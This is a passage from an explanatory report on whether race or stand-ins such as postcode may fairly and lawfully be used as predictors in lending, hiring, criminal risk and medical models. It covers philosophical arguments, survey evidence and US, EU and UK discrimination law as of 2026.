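Hellman's other argument is about a person's past. Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer charges her more. Hellman says the insurer *compounds* the injustice. The insurer uses the abuse as its reason for charging more and adds to the harm, because the abuse now costs Amy money as well.

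An institution can compound an injustice without knowing that it occurred. Aliyah lacks skills because the authorities unjustly underfunded her school, and an employer turns her down for lacking them. Hellman thinks the employer compounds the injustice by acting on one of its direct effects.

Her argument therefore counts against many race-blind predictors. Employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender who worries that using income is unfair to Black applicants replaces it with credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected these too. Low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and his chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health.

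More accurate data would reduce label bias, for example in arrest records, but would not solve this problem, because the lender's data on Darnell's low salary are already correct. Hellman expects cases like his to make up more of the problem as data improve.

Hellman doesn't conclude that the lender must approve the loan, because other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Someone may leave an abusive partner, for example, even if the partner became abusive after suffering abuse. In hiring and lending, the principle may only help people who narrowly miss the standard. In Amy's case, she thinks it is strong enough that insurers should not charge more. But an insurer that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals, so the law may have to require it of all insurers.

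Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early, and child abuse has made one man's personality more violent. The state considers only his personality and would use the same test in a world without child abuse, whereas using a record of the abuse against him would seem objectionable. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any equally dangerous prisoner who is as badly off and no more to blame. He also imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa whom an employer rejects because of a generalisation about Black applicants. She has suffered little racial injustice that the employer could compound, yet the rejection seems just as wrong.

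Eidelson's own objection concerns future effects. When race correlates with poverty and poor schooling, employers learn to treat race as a sign of low skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire skills, so the stereotype becomes more accurate. Segregation makes this worse, because people whose friends and neighbours are also poor have fewer contacts who could help them find work. Using an accurate model to give opportunities to the people most likely to succeed will keep the pattern going. Even an employer who knew for certain which applicants would do best would have the same effect.

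The two views can lead to different decisions. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women, but women's shorter average height is not the result of any wrong done to them, so Eidelson can object to the rule on grounds that Hellman's principle does not provide. If easier lending left many Black borrowers bankrupt, Eidelson's argument would favour the stricter criteria. His view is easier for a lender to apply because it doesn't require tracing why each applicant is poor, but it offers little guidance on what the lender owes Darnell in particular.

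Both arguments can favour using race when a score is used to provide help. For example, if unequal care has left Black patients with poorer records of family history, a race-blind score passes on the effects of that injustice, and adding race can correct the resulting errors.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

A common test for discrimination is whether the decision would have been the same if the person had been of another race. In *audit studies*, researchers send employers applications that differ only in some sign of race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known audit study from 2004, in which CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview than CVs with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to models.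 It defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same in an imagined world where the person belonged to a different group.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that tests for discrimination that change only a person's race misunderstand what race is. If race is a product of slavery, segregation and their consequences, it can't be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. Race also affects what other facts mean. An employer would infer something different from a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, if the applicant were White rather than Black, so the two applicants would differ in more than race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that measuring the effect of race alone is not enough to detect discrimination. One also needs an account of what racial categories mean in a society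 and a moral view of what fair treatment requires. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a similar worry that fairness tests for algorithms may depend on an incoherent theory of race.

Mossé and colleagues defend the causal approach with an analogy. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. Nobody can turn the object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but it is still true that the bird pecked because the object was red. They suggest that race is likewise a general description of more specific facts. A researcher who asks what race caused has to change some of those facts and should state which ones.

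This choice can decide whether a model passes the test. In the earlier example of North and South, a race-blind model gives everyone in North a score of 20% and everyone in South 12%. If a tester changes only the race of a group B member in North, the score stays at 20% and the model passes, as would any model that does not use race. But if the tester considers living in a segregated neighbourhood part of belonging to group B, changing the person's race also means moving them to South. The score then falls to 12%, and the model fails.

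Tests that switch a name or a label are still worth running, because they can catch an employer or a language model that reacts to the label. A failure is good evidence of discrimination, but a model that passes may still be reacting to other information that correlates with race, so a pass is only weak evidence of fairness.

### The perfect proxy problem

Suppose a court removes race from its risk model, but the model uses a combination of permitted variables that carries all the predictive information in race. Adding race back would then change nobody's risk category. Davies and Douglas call such a combination a *perfect proxy* and ask whether using it is any better than using race.

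The consequences for defendants are no better, because the same people get the same scores and the same sentences. An imperfect proxy may be milder, but not always. Suppose that members of a group are poorer, which raises their risk of reoffending by 10 percentage points, but also have stronger family ties, which lower it by 6, so the true gap is 4 points. A tool that measures poverty but not family ties will show a gap of 10. The group would fare better under a perfect proxy, which would show the gap of 4.

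So if using permitted variables is better than using race, the reason must be something other than the results. One possible reason is the institution's intention. A bank that selects postcodes to avoid Black customers does wrong even if it never asks about race, while a bank that selects them to avoid floods does not. But people with the worst motives may prefer proxies, because proxies attract less attention than the open use of race. Intention also offers little guidance when a model learns the pattern without its developers knowing. Once they find out, they have to decide whether to keep using it, and if they do so without caring about the effects, their attitude is open to criticism too.

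Another possible reason is how the variables are causally related to the outcome. The definition of a perfect proxy covers two different situations. In one, blood pressure fully explains why Black patients have more heart disease. In the other, a model infers people's race from their surnames and addresses and uses it to adjust their scores. Lowering a patient's blood pressure would reduce both their risk and their score, whereas changing a surname would change only the score. Using blood pressure is clearly better than using race, but using surnames is not.

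Many variables fall between blood pressure and surnames. A person's neighbourhood, for example, may affect their chances of reoffending and also reveal their race. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when a decision based on such a factor is a decision based on race. She argues that we need a theory of how society constructs race to answer this, and that we cannot answer it by separating the causal effects of race from one another. If segregated housing is part of what race is, a decision based on neighbourhood may itself be a decision based on race.

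Davies and Douglas put most weight on public meaning. They imagine two neighbouring towns, Springfield and Shelbyville. Springfielders hate everyone from Shelbyville but have never been there. Then one of them visits and discovers that Shelbyville's residents are all Black, Springfield's are all White, and racism drove Shelbyville's founders out of Springfield. Soon most Springfielders know this, and they keep saying that they want nothing to do with Shelbyville. The same words now plausibly express contempt for Black people. This would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55% Black and Springfield 55% White.

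Davies and Douglas argue by analogy that using a risk model could become as disrespectful as using race openly once people know that the model contains a perfect proxy. They limit this claim to cases where the group has a known history of racial oppression, the court has done nothing to reduce the harm, and members of the group reasonably see this inaction as indifference. A court that discovers a proxy could therefore try to reduce the harm by correcting the scores, even if that requires data on race, or by responding to high scores with support instead of longer sentences.

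Public meaning explains why a discovery can change what an institution ought to do, but it is hard to apply in advance because people may disagree about what a practice expresses. The causal question is more useful to someone building a model, who can ask whether each variable helps explain the outcome or mainly reveals who the person is.

### Scores for need and scores for success

In *This One Factor Could Make Or Break How Useful AI Will Be*, the health economist Anirban Basu asks what a score is for. He starts from the principle of equality of opportunity, which holds that people should not do worse because of circumstances outside their control, such as racism or their parents' income, but that differences resulting from their own efforts are acceptable. An institution can use a prediction to *compensate* people for bad circumstances or to *reward* those it expects to do well.

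Suppose that two patients with kidney failure have the same age and test results but belong to different groups of equal size. These are their expected remaining years of life:

| | Group A | Group B | Estimate without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| With a transplant | 14 | 10 | 12 |

If the kidney goes to the patient who would die soonest without it, using race favours the patient from group B. If it goes to the patient who would live longest with it, using race favours the patient from group A. Without race, the two patients tie in both cases. So the same kind of information helps the disadvantaged group under a rule based on need and harms it under a rule based on expected success.

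Following this pattern, Basu recommends including race in *diagnostic* models, which estimate something that has already happened, such as whether a patient has a tumour. For *prognostic* models, which predict future outcomes, he recommends including race when the aim is to compensate people but not when it is to reward them, because race would then stand in for hardships that limit what people can achieve. Leaving race out isn't a complete remedy. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist, Basu says that discrimination is likely in any score that rewards predicted success, and that including race makes it worse.

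Basu's rule for diagnosis is harder to defend. The old kidney equation was diagnostic because it estimated patients' present condition. Basu cites 2021 research in which removing race from the equation increased errors for both Black patients and others. Yet the race adjustment made Black patients wait longer for a place on the transplant list. A more accurate estimate helps a disadvantaged group only if the errors it corrects were hurting that group.

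Some scores are used neither to compensate people nor to reward them. Basu expects his approach to extend to crime, but a court that detains a defendant is mainly trying to protect other people, not to meet the defendant's needs or reward anyone's efforts. The distinction between compensation and reward therefore gives no clear answer about race in that case.

### A screening score and an admissions score

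Cancer screening fits the distinction well. A score that predicts advanced breast cancer directs scans to women who need them, so Basu's rule supports including race. With race included, the score flags more of the Black women who will develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian women who will.

The lung cancer model that estimates how many days of life a scan would add combines need and reward. A smoker's risk of dying of lung cancer measures need, while how long they would live if they did not die of it affects how much the scan would achieve. The researchers propose ignoring a group's shorter life expectancy where counting it would deny someone a scan, which is close to what Basu's distinction implies they should do.

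Universities choose applicants mostly by how well they expect them to do. Suppose a university admits applicants whose predicted grade average is at least 3.1. Among applicants with the same school record, White students later average 3.2 and Black students 3.0, because more of the Black students have to take paid work during term. If the two groups are the same size, a race-blind model predicts 3.1 for everyone, and the university admits them all. A race-aware model predicts grades more accurately, giving 3.2 for the White applicants and 3.0 for the Black applicants, so the university rejects the Black applicants. They lose their places because of a hardship that many in their group face, whether or not they face it themselves.

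Whether including race helps or harms Black students depends on whether a race-blind model overestimates or underestimates them. If they did better at university than their school records suggested, perhaps because their schools had taught them badly, the model would underestimate them. Including race would then raise their scores, and a blanket rule against using it would work against them.

Eidelson points out a further problem, which remains even when a model ignores race. Disadvantaged applicants who would succeed often look less promising beforehand than other applicants who would succeed. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of doing well. In group A, 500 people have an 80% chance, and in group B, 200 do. On average, 500 people in group A and 320 in group B would do well, so group B has 39% of the applicants who would succeed.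 But if the university admits only people with an 80% chance, group B gets 200 of the 700 places, or 29%.

The university could instead use the same forecasts after admission to offer tutoring and grants to the students with the lowest predicted grades. This would compensate for hardship, and including race in the forecasts would bring help to more Black students. The university would still have to avoid labelling the students it helps as likely failures, and asking students whether they work during term would be a better way to identify who needs a grant.

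### What patients and the public accept

Evidence on public attitudes comes mainly from medicine. For *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,750 American adults in September 2024. They included extra samples of Asian, Black and Hispanic people and weighted the answers to represent the country. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. The share who wanted it left out was 29% among Black respondents, 30% among Hispanic respondents, and 17% among both Asian and White respondents.

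The wording probably affected these answers, since few people would want their doctor to ignore useful information. When the researchers asked whether there were "no circumstances" in which a doctor should use the respondent's race, 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Support for using race was still far greater than opposition, but it was weaker than with the earlier wording.

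Respondents were more uneasy about some of the variables that might replace race. The researchers described an imaginary algorithm that predicts cancer risk and asked which inputs would make people uncomfortable:

| Input | Share who were uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Income | 39% |
| Zip code | 22% |
| Race | 9% |

The survey didn't establish why. People may regard income as private, or may not see what an address has to do with cancer. Either way, a hospital that replaces race with social and economic data can't assume that patients will trust the new score more.

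While 31% were uncomfortable with a doctor using race without asking, only 8% were uncomfortable if the doctor first discussed how and why with them. Yet only 9% said anyone had ever told them that their race played a part in a medical decision.

These answers concern imaginary cases in which a doctor is trying to help the respondent, so they don't show what people would accept from a court, a lender or a university. Diao and colleagues also say that patients' preferences are not enough to justify using race or leaving it out. Even a large majority cannot consent for the fifth of patients who object. But a clinic could respect both views by explaining the score, telling patients how much less accurate it might be without race, and letting them decide whether to include their race.

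## When does the law permit race, or a stand-in for it, as a predictor?

In the United States, whether the law permits race or a stand-in for it as a predictor depends mostly on who uses the model, what they decide with it and at what stage they use race. Courts and regulators are strictest about models that use a person's race to score that person. They have said much less about using race to build or test a model. They disagree most about neutral inputs such as postcode, and federal policy on those inputs changed sharply in 2025 and 2026.

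Almost all of these rules concern decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, a job or a home. Discrimination law therefore rarely applies when a lawyer forecasts how a judge will rule, although France bans some such forecasts to protect judges.

### Race as an input

A government that classifies people by race faces *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. It must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, roughly meaning that it uses race no more than it has to. A court system that added race to a risk score would therefore have to explain why other information wasn't good enough, even if race made the score more accurate. That would be hard if race improved accuracy as little as it did in the New York bail data.

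In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against two universities that gave weight to applicants' race, partly because nobody could measure whether they had achieved goals such as training future leaders. A risk score's goal is easier to measure, since an agency can count how many people reoffend. But the Court also objected to treating race as a sign of what an individual is like, and a model that uses race to predict behaviour does something similar. Courts apply a less demanding test to the use of sex, although Eric Loomis did not challenge his COMPAS score under that test.

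Private companies must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in lending, the Fair Housing Act in home sales, rentals and home loans, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in employment. A lender can't justify using race by showing that it predicts default. Under the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use age on certain conditions, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". Since 1991, Congress has also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, so they can't use fairness methods that equalise error rates in a hiring test by giving each racial group its own threshold.

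Lending law had an exception for programmes that help people who would otherwise be refused credit. A bank could, for example, open such a programme only to Black applicants. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders have been barred from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

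### Race in training or checking only

A developer can also use race to set a model's weights and then score everyone without it, as the averaging methods do. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this counts as disparate treatment.

One argument for permitting the use of race in training a model is that two applicants with the same record still get the same score, whatever their race. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers some support. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, but added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model before it scores anyone looks more like designing an exam than discarding one. Changing a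 model already in use is harder to classify, because some people who would have qualified under the old version no longer will.

The opposing argument is that the developer still chooses the weights because of their relation to race. In the Harvard case, the Court warned universities not to do indirectly what it had just forbidden them to do directly. In June 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers went further, concluding that the federal government may not coerce employers into adopting policies "motivated by race". That opinion concerns what the government may demand, so it doesn't make it illegal for employers to adopt such policies voluntarily, but it suggests how federal officials would view them.

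Much may depend on the developer's purpose. Averaging is meant to stop postcode from carrying information about race, so a lender that uses it can say it is trying to make race irrelevant. A lender that adjusts its model until Black and White approval rates match is aiming at a racial result. The first purpose should be easier to defend, but the second might also be lawful in some settings. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although opponents said the school board had adopted it to change the racial mix of students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

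Using race only to check a finished model carries less legal risk, because the check changes nobody's score. Lenders may collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test, and neither an agency nor an applicant may use the results of a privileged self-test against them. Some lenders wanted the CFPB to confirm that they could also check compliance by estimating applicants' race. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has openly criticized the usual method, which estimates race from surnames and addresses. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* calls such methods "dodgy" and cites criticism of their error rates for racial minorities.

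### How a disparate-impact claim works

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded more Black people than White people, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled them unlawful under Title VII even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

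The Constitution provides no such claim. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone who challenges a neutral government policy under the equal protection clause has had to prove a discriminatory purpose. A defendant therefore can't defeat a postcode-based risk score under that clause merely by showing that it rates Black people as higher risk.

Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply to a lender, which approves the 1,200 with the lowest predicted risk. It has tried three versions of its model:

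| Model | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap in approval rates | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With postcode | 480 | 720 | 24 points | 48 |
| Without postcode | 560 | 640 | 8 points | 54 |
| With rent payment records instead of postcode | 550 | 650 | 10 points | 48 |

If the lender uses the first version, a disparate-impact claim has three steps:

1. The applicants identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The 24-point gap isn't enough by itself, because 8 points of it remain without postcode. They can attribute the other 16 points to postcode.
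2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Using postcode prevents six defaults, so it has some evidence.
3. The applicants show that the lender could meet this need about as well with less disparity. If they could only propose deleting postcode, a court would have to decide whether six more defaults were acceptable. But rent records prevent just as many defaults with a much smaller gap, so the lender would probably lose.

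A court can decide whether the lender is liable without deciding whether postcode is a proxy for race. The lender could lose because it ignored an equally good alternative, even if postcode affects risk entirely in its own right, and it could win because no alternative predicts as well, even if most of postcode's predictive weight comes from its correlation with race.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

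The CFPB then changed Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since the 1970s, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed abolishing the test and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule, largely as proposed, on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

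Under the CFPB's new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they stand in for protected characteristics and a lender has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on those characteristics. This covers a lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black customers, but it doesn't seem to cover a model that learns to use postcode as a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

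It is less clear whether a lender is liable if it discovers this and keeps using the model. In constitutional cases, a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply the same standard here, knowing about the effect won't be enough for liability. The word "advantaging" also creates a risk for lenders that try to reduce disparities. A lender that switches to rent records to approve more Black applicants might be breaking the rule, while one that switches because those records predict as well as postcode has a good defence.

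The new rule also affects how lenders can use location before anyone applies. Regulation B bars lenders from discouraging people from applying because of a protected characteristic, and regulators had enforced this ban against lenders that avoided Black neighbourhoods. The ban now covers only words and images. Choosing where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement, so a lender could advertise only in the postcodes its model rates highly without violating this part of the regulation.

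The CFPB bases its decision on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no such phrase. Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report on the law said courts could consider the effects of lenders' practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide.

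Those who think ECOA allows disparate-impact claims also have a good argument from the Fair Housing Act. That act's section on home loans doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows such claims. The CFPB replies that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact claims, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. The difference is real, but the CFPB acknowledges that the Court explained this part of its decision only briefly. Since 2024, courts have had to decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency's interpretation, so they could reject the CFPB's.

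The CFPB also worries that lenders will balance racial outcomes to avoid being sued, and so treat individuals differently by race. Its opponents said that it had given no examples of this, and that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Both concerns are reasonable, but only the opponents' concern about proof applies to a lender that uses a poor predictor out of habit, since no one would find any intention to discriminate.

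On 7 August 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims, which it had brought under ECOA and its general power to stop unfair business practices. It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, including cases where a neutral policy is a pretext. The statement doesn't bind the FTC, so future commissioners could reverse it. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, describes the move as bringing the FTC into line with other agencies.

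Two lawsuits now challenge the CFPB rule. On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two fair-lending compliance companies sued in Washington, D.C. (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). The plaintiffs may have trouble establishing *standing*, the right to bring the case. An organisation must show that the rule directly interferes with its core activities (Mayer Brown, 2026). The compliance companies may find this easier, because lenders have less reason to pay for disparate-impact testing if nobody enforces the law.

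The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They object to the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouragement and the limits on special credit programmes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### What remains in force

The 2015 Supreme Court decision still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including claims against mortgage lenders. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the federal housing department among the agencies that have rejected or retreated from disparate impact. But an agency can't repeal a statute by declining to enforce it, so people who are refused a home loan can still sue without the department's help.

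Title VII still covers disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. Withdrawing them would not change the statute, but employers would have less guidance on how to comply with it.

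Applicants for other loans can still sue under ECOA and argue that the CFPB has misread it. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. Applicants refused credit since 21 July 2026 may therefore recover nothing, even if they are right about the law.

States can go further than the federal government. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending. Among other things, the state's attorney general objected to a model that had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender that uses a college's default rate, like one that uses a postcode, assesses applicants by what other people in the same place have done.

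New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The lender in the example above could comply without such decisions by using rent records instead of postcode, because they predict equally well. The association's argument is more convincing where a lender has no such alternative and could narrow the gap only by aiming for a particular racial result.

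### Medical tools

In medicine, federal rules don't completely ban race as an input. In May 2024, the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper formulas as well as AI. The rule applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal health funding. Since 1 May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

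A hospital could therefore keep race in a breast cancer model if it had good evidence that the model would miss more cancers without it. It would have more trouble defending a race-based lung formula that it had never examined. When the department judges whether a provider's efforts were reasonable, it can consider the provider's size and what the developer disclosed about the tool.

The duty to search for tools covers those with inputs that measure race, so a hospital could overlook a race-blind tool that uses medical costs to measure illness. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to that tool, but any discrimination may go unnoticed. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended its ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the duty concerning race in place.

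### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has banned both kinds of racial discrimination in access to goods and services since 2000. The exception for legitimate aims doesn't cover direct racial discrimination, so a lender can't justify it by showing that race predicts default.

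A Bulgarian case shows how this applies to neighbourhoods. An electricity company put its meters about six metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district, saying that people there had tampered with meters. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. A shopkeeper in the district who wasn't Roma complained. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could claim ethnic discrimination because the measure affected her along with her Roma neighbours. The measure would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced it for reasons related to ethnicity, and otherwise it could be indirect discrimination. By the same reasoning, a White borrower might be able to challenge a lender's treatment of a mostly Black postcode.

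The Court's best-known ruling on accurate predictions concerns sex. EU law used to let insurers charge men and women different prices if data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012, because a permanent exception contradicted the law's aim of equal treatment. The ruling did not depend on the insurers' statistics being wrong. The Court's adviser, Juliane Kokott, had argued that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for differences in how people live.

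The ruling still allows insurers to use some factors that are correlated with sex. Under the European Commission's guidance, car insurers may charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. A lender could make the same argument for postcode, but would need evidence that location affects repayment among otherwise similar people of the same ethnicity.

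To get that evidence, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it with other organisations and delete it when they have corrected the bias. Amendments in 2026 extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, but still require the processing to be strictly necessary. They also postponed the main duties for credit scoring systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

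Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses the same two categories as EU law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, has warned that an AI system can discriminate through data that stand in for a protected characteristic, even if its developers leave out the characteristic itself. British courts have sometimes treated the use of a very close stand-in as direct discrimination. In 1990, the House of Lords heard a case about a council that let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The judges found direct sex discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

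Postcode matches race much less closely than pension age matched sex, so a complaint about using postcode would usually be one of indirect discrimination. In 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants in such cases needn't explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage. A claimant could therefore rely on a gap in approval rates without showing how the model produced it. British data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnicity to monitor equality, subject to safeguards, so a British lender has more freedom than an American one to check its model for ethnic disparities.

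### One postcode model under three legal systems

Suppose that the lender in the earlier example chooses the model with postcode, did not intend to discriminate, and offers both personal loans and home loans. Whether refused applicants have a case depends on the loan and the place:

| Law | Can unintended disparity support a claim? | What the lender has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, personal loan | No under Regulation B, since 21 July 2026 | Nothing, unless there is evidence of intention |
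| US federal law, home loan | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | A business need for postcode |
| New Jersey law, either loan | Yes, unless the mortgage bankers' suit succeeds | A business need for postcode |
| EU law, either loan | Yes, as indirect racial discrimination | That postcode is appropriate and necessary |

The same score can therefore be lawful under federal law for a $10,000 personal loan and unlawful for a mortgage. If an email showed that a manager had kept postcode to reject Black applicants, the lender would probably be liable in every row of the table.

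When the lender has to justify using postcode, its own tests weaken its defence, because they show that rent records would prevent as many defaults as postcode does and cut the gap in approval rates from 24 points to 10. An applicant who obtained those results would have a strong case under the Fair Housing Act, and an EU court would have reason to doubt that postcode was necessary. If rent records weren't available, the lender's position would be better, because deleting postcode would lead to six more defaults.

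The lender needs data on race to measure the gap. US mortgage lenders already collect it, but for personal loans the lender would have to run a self-test or estimate race. In the EU, the lender could process ethnicity to look for bias if it met the AI Act's conditions, but it couldn't use ethnicity to assess a borrower. New EU rules that apply from 20 November 2026 expressly exclude such data from assessments for consumer loans.

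Switching to rent records would reduce the lender's legal risk everywhere. Rent records predict defaults as well as postcode does, so the lender could justify the change without aiming for a racial result. It should record that reason when it makes the change, because under the new Regulation B, whether the choice is lawful may depend on the lender's intention.
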